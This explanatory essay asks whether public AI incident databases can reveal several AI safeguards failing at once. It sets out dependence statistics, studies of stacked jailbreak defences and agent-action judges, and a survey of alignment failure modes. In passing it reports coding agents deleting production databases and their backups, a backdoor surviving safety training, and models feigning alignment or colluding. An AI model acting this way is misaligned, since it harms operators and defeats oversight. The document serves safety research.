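# Limits of AI Incident Databases for Detecting the Simultaneous Failure of Several Safeguards

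## Layered safeguards and the two public databases

An AI incident database is a public collection of events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Two of the best known are the AI Incident Database (AIID), which a small non-profit edits largely by hand, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, builds the AIM automatically from news articles. Researchers and policymakers use both to learn what goes wrong with AI in practice.

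A safeguard, or layer, is any measure meant to prevent, detect or contain harm from an AI system. Examples include training a model to refuse certain requests, a filter on its output, a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) around it, a monitor, and a human reviewer. Developers use several layers at once and rely on one to work when another fails. How much protection this provides depends on how often the layers fail together.

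### Why developers stack safeguards

No single safeguard is enough on its own. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's training, still work on language models despite years of effort to prevent them. Where the possible harm is catastrophic, even a small failure rate is too high. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, describe how AI safety researchers have responded by adopting defence in depth, an old engineering idea of using several protections, each meant to be sufficient, so that the system stays safe if some of them fail. The usual picture is the Swiss cheese model, in which every layer is a slice with holes and an accident gets through only where the holes line up. OpenAI lists defence in depth among the core principles of its safety work, and Google DeepMind appeals to it when discussing misuse of its models.

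Several safeguards do sometimes fail together. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues on a model with a "backdoor", a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. The backdoor could remain even after a combination of training on human feedback, fine-tuning on harmless and honest answers, and adversarial training (practice against hostile prompts).

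### One assistant, three layers

Suppose a furniture shop uses an AI assistant to answer its customers' email. Now and then somebody writes in pretending to be a customer and asks which address the sofa went to. The writer might be a former partner whom the real customer has moved away from, so a helpful answer could do serious harm. Three safeguards stand in the way:

- The model's developer has trained it to withhold personal details from people who have not shown who they are.
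- A separate filter scans every draft reply and blocks any that would send an address to an unverified person.
- An employee reads each draft that contains personal details before it goes out.

Each dishonest request is a *demand*, an occasion when a safeguard has to act, whether or not it succeeds. An ordinary question about delivery times is not a demand because the safeguards have nothing to stop.

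Suppose each layer, tested alone, misses 1 in 10 dishonest requests, which is a poor result for any single safeguard. If the layers fail independently, so that a miss by one makes the next no more or less likely to miss, the chance that all three miss is 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10, or 1/1,000. Out of 1,000 dishonest requests, 100 get past the model's training, 10 of those get past the filter, and 1 gets past the employee. Together, the three mediocre safeguards work as well as one excellent safeguard and probably cost less.

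If the layers instead always fail on the same requests, the 100 that get past the model also get past the filter and the employee. The system then releases 100 addresses, the same number as with the model alone.

Most real arrangements presumably lie somewhere between these two cases. Suppose the shop's software sometimes marks an account "identity verified" by mistake, and the assistant, the filter and the employee all rely on that mark. If the mark is wrong on 20 of the 1,000 requests, all three layers miss those 20. Suppose each layer also misses 80 of the remaining 980, independently of the others, so its overall miss rate is still 1 in 10. About 21 addresses then leak, roughly twenty times as many as if all the misses were independent.

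| Per 1,000 demands | Past the first layer | Past the first two | Past all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers fail independently | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| A wrong "verified" mark on 20 requests | 100 | about 27 | about 21 |
| Layers always fail together | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In every row, each layer misses 100 requests when tested alone. An organization that tested its safeguards one at a time would get the same three scores in all three cases and could not tell which case applied.

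The gap between independent and correlated failure rates grows as layers are added. Dung and Mai give an example of ten layers that each fail 1 time in 10. All ten fail together once in ten billion demands if their failures are independent, but once in ten if they are perfectly correlated. In the correlated case, a single technique that failed 1 time in 100 would be ten times safer than the whole stack.

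The shop also supplies the rest of the vocabulary.

A *partial failure* is an event in which at least one safeguard failed and another stopped the harm. For example, the model writes out the address and the filter blocks the draft. A *joint failure* is an event in which two or more safeguards failed on the same demand. If the model and the filter both fail and the employee catches the draft, the event is both a partial and a joint failure. A *complete failure* is a joint failure in which no safeguard stopped the harm, and the address goes out.

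*Dependence* is the degree to which one safeguard's failure raises another's chance of failing above its average rate. In the middle row of the table, the filter misses 10% of all requests but about 27% of those that have already got past the model. A *common cause* is a single condition that disables several safeguards at once. In this example, it is the wrong mark on the account. Shared credentials, suppliers and models can also be common causes. If the shop had built its filter on the same language model as its assistant, a message worded cleverly enough to get past one would be more likely than average to get past the other. Dependence can also make joint failure less likely. A shop that chose its filter to catch the requests its assistant tends to miss could have a joint failure rate below 1 in 1,000.

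A *near miss* is an event that could easily have caused harm but did not, though both databases define the term more narrowly. A *precursor* is an earlier event that showed the same weakness as a later harmful one. If the employee happens to know the real customer, notices the wrong mark in March and stops the reply, that is a near miss. If the same fault exposes an address in May, the March event was also a precursor. Had the shop recorded it, it might have repaired the software in April.

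Theory can only partly show how much dependence there is among the safeguards of real AI systems. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques, meaning methods for making a model behave as its developers intend, against seven conditions under which such techniques might fail. They tentatively concluded that many of the conditions are common to several techniques, though with notable variation. To their knowledge, no earlier work had been dedicated to the question. They reasoned about how each technique works and did not count actual failures. They also considered only training and design, leaving out monitoring and other controls that developers place around a finished model. Studying how safeguards behave in use requires records of events, and the public databases are the obvious place to look for them.

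### The AI Incident Database

The machine-learning researcher Sean McGregor started the AI Incident Database (AIID) as a spreadsheet in late 2018. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) recalls his reason for starting it, which was that aviation and nuclear power systematically collect their failures and learn from them, whereas AI companies had no shared record of failures and kept repeating one another's mistakes. The project was first supported by the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that technology companies fund and govern jointly with civil-society groups. The database opened to the public in November 2020. It is now run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit that McGregor and his colleagues set up to maintain it.

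McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, designed the AI Incident Database to help users answer one question: "what can go wrong when someone deploys this system"? He intended it for product managers, risk officers, engineers and researchers. For instance, a risk officer at a social network about to launch automatic translation could search for "translate" and find the case of a man who was arrested after his "good morning" was translated as "attack them". McGregor's two models were the aviation accident database, which includes expert investigators' findings alongside the details of each flight, and the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, which gives every publicly known software weakness a number that anyone can cite.

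The AIID has such numbers too. An incident is the event, and the reports attached to it are documents about the event, mostly from the press. The early entry on the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, grouped 18 reports under incident number 3. The distinction matters when people quote the database's size, because it holds far more reports than incidents. It had a little over 1,000 reports at its launch, and *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) gives a figure of more than 3,300. By May 2026 there were 6,173, according to the slides of McGregor's talk *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026). In November 2026 the database's front page showed incident numbers up to 1814.

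Anyone may submit a report, people review it, and people and software classify it. Very few people do this work. The AI Incident Database names two incident editors, McGregor and Daniel Atherton, and its leaderboard credits Atherton with 902 new incidents and the next named contributor with 93. McGregor (2026), in *Funding the AIID*, reports more than 400,000 active users in 2025 and a tight budget.

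### The OECD's monitor

The AIM is newer and works differently. An OECD expert group on AI incidents started it with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a philanthropy. According to the OECD's overview *AI Incidents*, its first phase began in 2023. When the OECD released the first version, it said the monitor would meet the need for real-time evidence to inform AI policy decisions and lay the groundwork for a common framework in which governments and companies could report incidents.

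The OECD monitor draws on news articles. A commercial service, Event Registry, collects the articles and groups those about the same event, and language models then sort the groups and write the summaries. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* separates incidents, in which an AI system led to actual harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could.

At the start of December 2026, the front page of the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* showed a total of about 19,533 incidents and hazards. That is more than ten times the AIID's highest incident number, but the total includes hazards, so it doesn't show that the AIM has found ten times as much harm. The hazards on the front page that week included a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre into orbit, and a former OpenAI researcher's warning that advanced AI might one day wipe out asset prices.

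### What the databases claim to be

It would be unfair to fault either database for failing at a task it never took on. The AI Incident Database (AIID) aims to index "harms or near harms realized in the real world" so that people can learn from them. Its lead editor warns readers against treating this archive of cases as a survey. In the summer of 2026, the AIID gained a large cluster of incidents from Kosovo. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that reports of manipulated media around an election there had prompted him to search the local press and work backwards. The cluster partly reflects where an editor looked, and he says that such concentrations do not measure how often harms occur.

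McGregor also intended the AIID to be only one part of a larger system, in which companies and governments would collect and share their own incident data. He writes that this system "has not materialized in the way we hoped".

The OECD is just as modest about the AIM, which it labels a beta version and an "automated media discourse monitor". In its overview, it calls the monitor a "reality check" on its definitions and reporting framework, "not the final product", and expects incidents in the media and academic publications to be only a small subset of all incidents. It also says that it does not independently verify the third-party information it displays. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the collected material into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage over time. This is a sensible use of news data, and the title makes clear that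 the data come from media reports.

Neither body, then, has promised to record which safeguards an AI system had, which of them failed, or whether they failed together. Still, it is reasonable to ask how far their records can go. Both organisations want past events to help prevent future ones, and the AIID took its inspiration from aviation, where investigators examine technological and human factors together. These are also among the largest bodies of evidence that an outsider can consult without a developer's permission. (Other public collections exist. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) names the AIID and a similar archive called AIAAIC as the two that have gained prominence, and describes both as drawing mainly on news and trade media.)

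Each database holds a case that appears to show several safeguards failing together. In April 2026 the AIM added OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). A coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software with little supervision, misread a routine task and erased the entire production database and all the backups of PocketOS, a platform for rental businesses. The outage lasted 30 hours. The AIID lists a similar case as incident 1424, in which another coding agent reportedly deleted the database of DataTalks.Club along with its snapshots, the stored copies normally used to restore it. The source, AI Incident Database's *Report 7027* (2026), is a newsletter post titled "How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS".

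In both cases, the agent deleted a live database and the backup was reportedly lost too. The backup and whatever should have kept the agent from deleting the database therefore seem to have failed together in each case, perhaps from a common cause, if the same permission gave the agent access to both the data and the copies. Confirming this would require knowing which protections each company had in place and why each one failed. Judging how typical such cases are would also require records of similar attempts that a permission check stopped, and these seldom make the news.

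Can the AIID and the AIM, as they stand, show whether the safeguards on AI systems tend to fail together? If not, what would a record have to contain to show this?

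## What data would show that safeguards fail together

If every demand tests two safeguards, A and B, each demand ends in one of four ways: both hold, only A fails, only B fails, or both fail. In the furniture shop, A might be the model's training and B the filter on its drafts. The counts of demands in each group form a two-by-two table, from which anyone can calculate the usual measures of dependence.

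The table below gives the counts for two invented worlds with 10,000 demands each.

| | B holds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | World 1: 8,100. World 2: 9,720 | World 1: 900. World 2: 90 |
| A fails | World 1: 900. World 2: 90 | World 1: 100. World 2: 100 |

In world 1, A and B each fail on 1,000 of the 10,000 demands, or 1 in 10. If their failures are independent, B should fail on a tenth of the 1,000 demands on which A fails. That gives 100 joint failures, which matches the table. In world 2, each safeguard fails on only 190 demands. Independence predicts about 3.6 joint failures (190 × 190 ÷ 10,000), but there are 100.

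### Measures of dependence

The simplest measure is the ratio of observed to expected joint failures. It is 1 in world 1 and about 28 in world 2. The ratio is easy to read but hard to compare between systems, because its maximum depends on how often the safeguards fail. If two safeguards each fail half the time, the ratio cannot exceed 2, even if they fail on the same demands.

The phi coefficient, φ, is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to yes-or-no outcomes. If P(A) and P(B) are the shares of demands on which each safeguard fails, and P(both) is the share on which they fail together, then

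φ = [P(both) − P(A) × P(B)] ÷ √[P(A) × (1 − P(A)) × P(B) × (1 − P(B))]

The correlation between the two safeguards' failures is 0 when the safeguards are independent, 1 when they fail on exactly the same demands, and negative when each tends to fail where the other works. In world 2 it is (0.01 − 0.00036) ÷ (0.019 × 0.981), or about 0.52.

φ also has a ceiling when one safeguard is much better than the other. Suppose A fails on 1% of demands and B on 50%. Even if B fails on every demand that A misses, φ only reaches 0.10. For this reason Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, gives each φ alongside its value as a share of the maximum that the two failure rates allow.

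Engineers who work with redundant equipment, such as paired pumps, use the beta factor, which is the probability that, when one unit fails, a common cause has disabled the other as well. In world 1 it is zero, since coincidence alone would produce 100 joint failures. In world 2, coincidence explains roughly one of the 100, so about 99 of A's 190 failures come from a common cause and the beta factor is about 0.52. It is so close to φ because A and B fail equally often. This calculation assumes that all joint failures beyond the number expected from coincidence have a common cause. It is better to investigate each joint failure to find out, as the nuclear industry does.

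Designers without failure counts have to guess how often safeguards fail together. *CivicShield* (2026), a proposed set of defences for government chatbots, first multiplies the estimated miss rates of its layers. Because layers that all analyse meaning may miss the same things, it then corrects the result with a correlation factor between 0 and 1. This factor is an assumption, and φ can't simply be used in its place, because the formula would need a factor of about 0.84 to produce world 2's 100 joint failures, whereas φ is 0.52.

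### What an archive of harms leaves out

Suppose an archive collects only cases of harm. Harm happens when both safeguards fail, so the archive holds 100 events in either world, and readers could not tell whether it came from world 1 or world 2.

The difference matters to the system's operator. In world 1, both safeguards are poor, and the operator could reduce the harm by improving either one. In world 2, the safeguards are about five times as reliable, and the operator should look for whatever makes them fail together.

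If the database also included partial failures, a reader could see that B fails in 10% of A's failures in world 1 and in 53% of them in world 2. To know whether 10% is high, the reader would also need B's failure rate over all demands, which requires a count of the demands on which both safeguards held.

Leaving out that count can even reverse the answer. An analyst who calculated φ from world 2's 280 failures alone would get −0.47, which would make it look as if each safeguard tended to hold when the other failed. This happens because the archive leaves out events with no failure, so in every recorded event where A held, B must have failed.

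### How reporting distorts the counts

Real archives do not receive every failure. Suppose that in world 1 all 100 joint failures get reported, because they hurt somebody, but only one partial failure in fifty does. The archive then has 100 joint failures, 18 failures of A alone and 18 of B alone. B appears to fail in 100 of A's 118 failures, or 85%, when the true figure is 10%. The same reporting rates in world 2 would raise the figure from 53% to 98%, so safeguards would appear to fail together nearly always in both worlds, even though the true figures are very different.

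A second distortion has the opposite effect, making joint failures look less common than they are. When a safeguard meant to detect problems fails, the people who would have reported the event may never learn of it. Suppose B is a monitor, and 80 of world 2's 100 joint failures go unnoticed while every partial failure is recorded. B then appears to fail in 20 of A's 110 known failures, or 18% instead of 53%. If all 100 joint failures went unnoticed, the database would contain no cases of A and B failing together.

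Both distortions can affect the same archive. An analyst who doesn't know how large each one is cannot correct for them or be sure whether the combined error is an overestimate or an underestimate.

### When the first layer blocks, the second goes untested

A company with complete logs has a different problem. Many stacks work in sequence: if A blocks a demand, B never receives it.

In world 2, such a log would show that A blocked 9,810 demands and passed 190 to B, which stopped 90 and missed 100, a failure rate of 53%. B is a good safeguard in world 2, but it has the same blind spots as A. It would have failed on fewer than 1% of the demands that A blocked. The log would look the same if B were a bad safeguard that failed on 53% of all demands, independently of A. The company would need a second layer of a different kind to fix shared blind spots, but it could replace a bad B with any better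 safeguard.

The company can find out whether safeguard B would also have blocked the requests that safeguard A blocks by running B on them in the background and recording its verdicts without acting on them. A random sample of these requests is enough, provided the company records how large the sample was.

Even this can be awkward. If the shop's assistant refuses to write out an address, the filter has no draft to check, so the shop would have to produce a test draft some other way. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) also point out in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that some layers change the prompt or add instructions to it, so the next layer in a working stack judges something different from what the user sent. The log therefore has to include the input that each layer received.

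### How many demands are enough

Suppose safeguards A and B have handled *n* demands without failing together. Their true rate of joint failure, *p*, could still be above zero. The chance of seeing no joint failure in *n* demands is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once *p* is larger than about 3/*n*. We can therefore be 95% confident that *p* is at most about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. The rule assumes that the demands are independent and typical of those to come.

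In one of Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments, a stack of seven safeguards let through none of 300 attacks. By the rule of three, the true rate of successful attacks could still be as high as 1%. It could be somewhat higher, because the 300 attempts covered only 100 different harmful requests, each tried three times. Alotaibi and Ahmed were therefore right not to call the result a measured zero.

If two good safeguards each fail once in 1,000 demands, independence predicts one joint failure in a million demands. Supporting that prediction would take about three million demands without a joint failure. Strong dependence can be detected with far fewer demands. In world 2, 300 demands would produce three joint failures on average, whereas independence predicts about one in every 2,800 demands.

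A harm archive is of little use for showing whether safeguards fail together because it doesn't record how many times they were used. If it contains no joint failures of a particular pair of safeguards, the pair may be excellent, or hardly anyone may be using it.

### Why hard cases make separate safeguards fail together

Even if a company has all four counts and finds far more joint failures than independence predicts, its safeguards may not share a flaw.

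Two safeguards can fail together more often than independence predicts if the same demands are hard for both, even if nothing else connects them. For example, they might face 1,000 demands, of which 900 are easy and 100 are hard. Neither safeguard ever fails on an easy demand. On each hard one, each has a 50% chance of failing, whether or not the other fails. Each safeguard then fails on an average of 50 demands, or 5% of the total, so independence across all 1,000 demands predicts 2.5 joint failures. But both safeguards fail on a quarter of the hard demands, which makes 25 joint failures. The ratio of observed to expected joint failures is therefore 10.

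Let θ be the chance that a safeguard fails on a particular demand, and suppose it is the same for both safeguards. The joint failure rate is the average of θ², which equals the square of the average θ plus the variance of θ. In the example, that is 0.0025 + 0.0225 = 0.025. Assuming independence gives only the first term, but the variance is above zero whenever some demands are harder than others.

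Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, developed the theory for computer programs. They showed that differences in difficulty between inputs are enough to make programs fail together, even when separate teams write them independently. At the time, engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program and combining the outputs by vote. They expected that programs written independently would also fail independently.

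In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether radar signals call for launching an interceptor missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. The researchers then ran every version on a million random test cases.

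Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the other 21 were right more than 99% of the time. But several programs failed on the same test substantially more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, and on some tests eight failed at once. The students gave surprisingly similar answers when the researchers asked them which parts of the problem had been hardest.

A joint failure does the same harm whether it came from a shared flaw or a hard case, but the repair differs. Removing a shared credential will not help with demands that are hard for both layers, which require a layer with different weaknesses. An analyst can tell the two causes apart by comparing demands of similar difficulty. In the invented example, the dependence disappears when the analyst looks only at the 100 hard demands.

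### Two measurements of stacked defences

Two studies from 2026 applied these measures to language models, and both tried to separate shared flaws from difficulty.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on each of two small open-weight models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat. The safeguards included prompt filters, probes that read the model's internal activity, and a guard model (a separate language model that classifies prompts and replies). For each of 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark, an automated adversary tried to get past each safeguard in turn, adapting its prompts to the one it faced. The researchers repeated the experiment three times. The resulting φ values measure whether two safeguards are vulnerable on the same requests, which is not quite the same as failing on the same demand, because the prompts differed from one safeguard to the next.

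On Vicuna, the 15 pairs without the guard model had φ values between 0.488 and 0.646. The researchers had also attacked Vicuna several times with no safeguard in place, and the φ between the outcomes of two such runs averaged 0.620. No pair of safeguards exceeded that average by more than 0.026, which was well within the noise, so the pairs' high φ values don't show that the safeguards shared weaknesses.

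Much of the agreement arose because some requests were easier to get answered than others. Adjusting for how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model lowered the average φ by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. The same adjustment lowered it by only 34% on Llama-2, which refuses far more readily. The safeguards were certainly not independent, but the experiment gives no good reason to blame particular pairs of them.

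The guard model was the exception, with φ values between 0.014 and 0.110. It let through only 3% of the attacks, which is too few failures to correlate with anything, so the low values don't prove independence. Alotaibi and Ahmed admit that their method is informative only for weak defences, although developers most want to know about strong ones. The guard's strength also varied with the type of attack. It let through 19% of attacks of a second type, which used about a thirtieth of the search budget.

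The researchers also gave all seven safeguards the same 800 prompts, much as a company would in a background run. The φ between two of the safeguards was exactly 1.000, because neither blocked any prompts and both passed on the model's own answers. Without the results for the unprotected model, this would have looked like perfect dependence between two working defences.

Their most practical result came from attacking the combined safeguards. Without the guard model, the six remaining safeguards on Vicuna let through 57% of attacks, compared with the 47% they had predicted by counting the requests that beat every safeguard separately. On Llama-2, 6.3% got through, compared with a predicted 1.3%. Even good records of how each safeguard performed on its own would therefore have made the combination look safer than it was.

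Yang studied safeguards that check each action an AI agent proposes, such as a command to delete files, before the agent carries it out. The stack's five layers were a set of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in the action's text and four language models acting as judges. Three of the judges were Claude models, and the records list the fourth as GPT-5.5. All five layers gave a verdict on the same 1,119 actions, of which 560 were dangerous enough that a layer should have blocked them. The results fill in all four cells of the table because every layer checked every action, whatever the other layers decided.

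Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 dangerous actions. If their misses were independent, both judges would have missed about 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%, or 29 actions. The rules missed 13.4%. If their misses were independent of those of one of these judges, that judge and the rules would both have missed 1.4% of the actions, and they both missed 1.3%.

| | Alotaibi and Ahmed | Yang |
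|---|---|---|
| Layers | Seven, around each of two models | One rule set and four language-model judges |
| Test cases | 100 harmful requests, three repeats | 560 dangerous agent actions |
| Adversary | Adapts to each safeguard | None |
| φ | 0.488 to 0.646 for 15 pairs on Vicuna; 0.620 with no safeguard | 0.33 to 0.60 for pairs of judges; −0.03 to 0.05 for the rules with a judge |
| Part due to difficulty | 71% of the average φ on Vicuna, 34% on Llama-2 | 32% to 62% of the excess joint failures of judges |

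Yang also converts the joint miss rate into the number of independent layers that would produce it. Any two judges were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 layers, all four judges together to about 1.65, and the rules plus one judge to 1.9 to 2.1. The two safeguards in world 2 would be equivalent to about 1.2. A fifth judge, from DeepSeek, overlapped with the others about as much as the three Claude models overlapped with one another, so using a model from a different company did not make the judges more independent.

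A layer's own score was a poor guide to what it added to the stack. When Yang added a pack of rules for cloud services, the rule set's miss rate fell by a fifth, but the stack caught nothing new because three judges together had already caught every action that the new rules caught.

The evidence is too weak to conclude that a developer should just pair a language model with some fixed rules. Yang's statistical tests found no dependence between the rules and the judges, but they did not establish independence either. The test cases came from the same project as the rules, and its developers had used some of them to tune or patch the rules. The rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions in one set that they did not target. On a collection of risky code from another team, the pairs of rules and judges fell about midway between independence and complete overlap. No adversary was trying to exploit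 whatever the layers had in common.

Yang measured each action's difficulty by how many of the other layers had missed it. Difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the judges' excess joint failures, depending on which layers were included in the score and what counted as a miss. Yang concludes that the data cannot determine this share, and that the unexplained remainder is not evidence of a shared flaw.

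In the study, a judge could allow an action, block it, or refer it to a human reviewer. One judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Its miss rate was 1.4% if referrals count as catches and 9.8% if they count as misses. Five of the study's conclusions reversed depending on which count was used, and there was no way to tell which was right because the experiment had no human reviewer. A useful record would have to include what the reviewer did after each referral.

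In 50 of one judge's 112 batches, the model version that answered was not the one Yang had requested. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the change was a log field naming the model that had replied. A company that did not keep that field could unknowingly average the failures of two different safeguards.

### Shared weaknesses in alignment techniques

Neither experiment could test safeguards against AI systems more capable than today's. For that there are no counts, only arguments. Dung and Mai's comparison of alignment techniques is one such argument. They use *failure mode* for a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety, and their seven are:

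- Developers are unwilling to pay what the technique costs in money or performance.
- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
- A model starts pretending to be aligned early in its training.
- AI systems collude with one another.
- Training on one narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes the model misbehave in many other areas.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
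- The model draws dangerous lessons from its safety training when it meets new situations.

The paper then examines the techniques one at a time. For example, training on human ratings fails if people can no longer tell whether an answer is good, but collusion between AI systems does not threaten it, because people give the ratings. The counts below follow the paper's table.

| Technique | What it involves | Failure modes that apply |
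|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | People rate the model's answers | 5 |
| Learning from AI feedback | Another model rates them, using written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty | 2 |
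| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AI systems, whose combined work trains a stronger one | 2 |

The first three techniques are the cheapest to adopt, and five of the failure modes apply to all three. Dung and Mai put this down to their common basis: each adjusts an already trained model, and each relies on judging answers being easier than producing them. A developer who stacked all three would have much less protection than the number suggests. Scientist AI and iterated amplification look better but would cost far more. (The text of the paper is also harder on these two than its table is. It counts extreme capabilities against Scientist AI, and it says that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion.)

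They find debate and representation engineering the most promising pair. Debate could expose a model that is only pretending to be aligned, which representation engineering might miss, while representation engineering avoids most of debate's weaknesses. The only failure mode the two techniques share is dangerous generalisation from safety training, which applies to every technique except Scientist AI. It is still unclear whether debate works in practice or combines well with current training methods.

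Dung and Mai's analysis is weaker evidence about joint failure than the earlier tables of counts, and the overlaps it finds are not correlations. A "non-negligible chance" of failure could be 2% or 90%. If two techniques each fail 2% of the time under some condition, sharing that condition may matter very little. Dung and Mai also examined *general* failure modes, which many techniques are likely to share, and left out those peculiar to one technique. A different list would probably show less overlap. Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory and highly uncertain, which seems right.

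Still, nobody can wait for three million demands to learn whether safeguards hold against a deceptive and highly capable AI system. Until such systems exist, the only available method is to reason about mechanisms, which yields predictions that people could test on current systems. If Dung and Mai are right, training on human feedback and training on AI feedback should fail on the same demands more often than debate and representation engineering do, even among demands of similar difficulty. Testing this would require a record of how each technique performed on every demand, including those where nothing went wrong.

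## How each database decides what to record

Before an event reaches either database, somebody has to notice the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, keep a record of it and get that record to someone who reports it, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its scope. The people who run the databases control only these last two steps, and they have published their rules for both.

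Suppose the furniture shop's faulty software causes harm in May. A man pretends to be a customer he used to live with and asks where her sofa was delivered. The assistant drafts a reply containing her address, the filter lets it through and the employee approves it, because all three rely on the same wrong "identity verified" mark. The man goes to her home and threatens her, and a local newspaper runs the story.

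### How a news story becomes an AIID incident

Most AIID entries start when someone reads an article and submits it. When Mengesha and colleagues counted, 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions, and the rest were anonymous. Most contributors submit what they happen to come across, although some set up keyword alerts or search systematically.

An editor then decides what the article shows. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, give editors five questions to ask. The second version of their guide, dated 1 October 2026, puts them roughly like this:

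1. Is there a specific event, and not just a general risk or trend?
2. Can the editor identify an AI system, even if nobody knows the exact model?
3. Did the AI help to cause the harm?
4. Was there harm, or a credible near harm, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
5. Does at least one source support the essential facts?

The usual test for the third question is whether this particular harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. A failure to detect something can count as the AI's part in the event, so the filter's mistake is as relevant as the assistant's. But the editor only has to establish that the system played an important part and doesn't have to identify which of its layers failed.

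The shop's case passes all five. The editor then checks whether the database already has it. If it does, the editor adds the article to the existing incident as another report, and would do the same with a later lawsuit or official finding about the same event. Otherwise the event gets its own incident number.

If the same assistant gives out another customer's address in June because of another wrong mark, this would normally be a *variant*, a separate event with the same system, similar causes and similar harm. If a security researcher shows that the shop's filter is easy to fool, but nobody has exploited the weakness, the researcher's article is an *issue*. Issues are hazards, vulnerabilities and concerns that don't yet belong to any qualifying event.

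### The near-harm rule

Events that end without harm are harder to classify. Under Atherton and McGregor's rule, a near harm occurs when an AI system helps create a chain of events that could readily have caused harm, but an external factor prevents it. That factor has to be independent of the system and should not simply be "a built-in safeguard functioning ...".

They illustrate the rule with two robots. One behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, which counts as a near harm. The other detects its own abnormal movement and shuts itself down, which usually doesn't count as one.

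The shop's story could have ended in three ways:

- The assistant writes out the address and the filter blocks the draft. The filter belongs to the system and did its job, so this is not a near harm and does not become an incident.
- The assistant, the filter and the employee all miss the address. A technician from the shop's email provider, who is looking into an unrelated fault, notices the reply in the outgoing queue and holds it back. The technician is independent of the system, so this is a near harm and the AIID can record it as an incident.
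- All three miss the address and the reply goes out. This is an incident.

All of the shop's safeguards failed in both of the last two endings, and the customer escaped harm in one of them by luck. By default, an event without harm enters the database only if none of the system's own safeguards stopped it, so the near-harm rule lets in hardly any partial failures.

The rule can also exclude joint failures. If the assistant and the filter both miss the address and a third built-in check catches it, two safeguards have failed on the same demand. This would be valuable evidence of dependence between them, but the rule excludes it, as it does the first ending, because nobody was hurt.

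In the earlier example, the later layers stopped 99 of the 100 dishonest requests that got past the assistant, or about 79 when some accounts carried the wrong mark. If all the layers count as built in, none of these stopped requests would normally enter the AIID, even if there were complete public reports of each one.

Still, there are good reasons for the rule. A blocked draft usually means the system worked as intended, and a busy filter might block thousands a day, too many for a handful of editors to review. If these were recorded, a product manager using the database to learn what can go wrong would also have to search for the real harms among them.

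### Who counts as an outsider?

The boundary of the system isn't always clear. Atherton and McGregor define an AI system to include human operators and an organisation's workflows as well as the model. By that definition, the employee is probably part of the system, because reading drafts is a fixed step in the shop's process. A draft that she stops would then not be a near harm.

But if the factory stationed the worker there to watch the robot and cut its power in an emergency, the intervention looks much more like a safeguard working as designed. Editors have to judge such cases for themselves, and two careful editors could reasonably disagree. Such disagreements would affect any count of partial failures, because human review is one of the most common safeguards.

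In another of the guide's examples, which is a kind of partial failure, a fraudster clones someone's voice and a bank employee intervenes as the victim is about to transfer money. This counts as a near harm if a source documents both the chain of events and the intervention. The bank may well have trained its staff to look out for fraud, in which case the employee is a safeguard, but not part of the voice-cloning system. The AIID can therefore record harm that an outside safeguard prevented, though it usually leaves out harm that the system's own safeguards prevented.

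An attempted exploit against an AI system can also be a near harm if it put a real target in danger but was stopped by an outside intervention, a failed step or some independent circumstance. Atherton and McGregor add that editors should not treat every blocked probe as a near harm.

### Failures that stay inside testing

The guide also lists presumptive exclusions. One covers benchmark failures, model errors and hallucinations (false statements a model makes up) if they stay inside testing or private drafting and have no consequential use. For example, a legal citation invented by a lawyer's AI tool is an incident if the lawyer files it in court, but is normally a product error or an issue if the lawyer catches it in a private draft. Another exclusion covers demonstrations of a security weakness that cause no harm and no credible near harm outside the demonstration.

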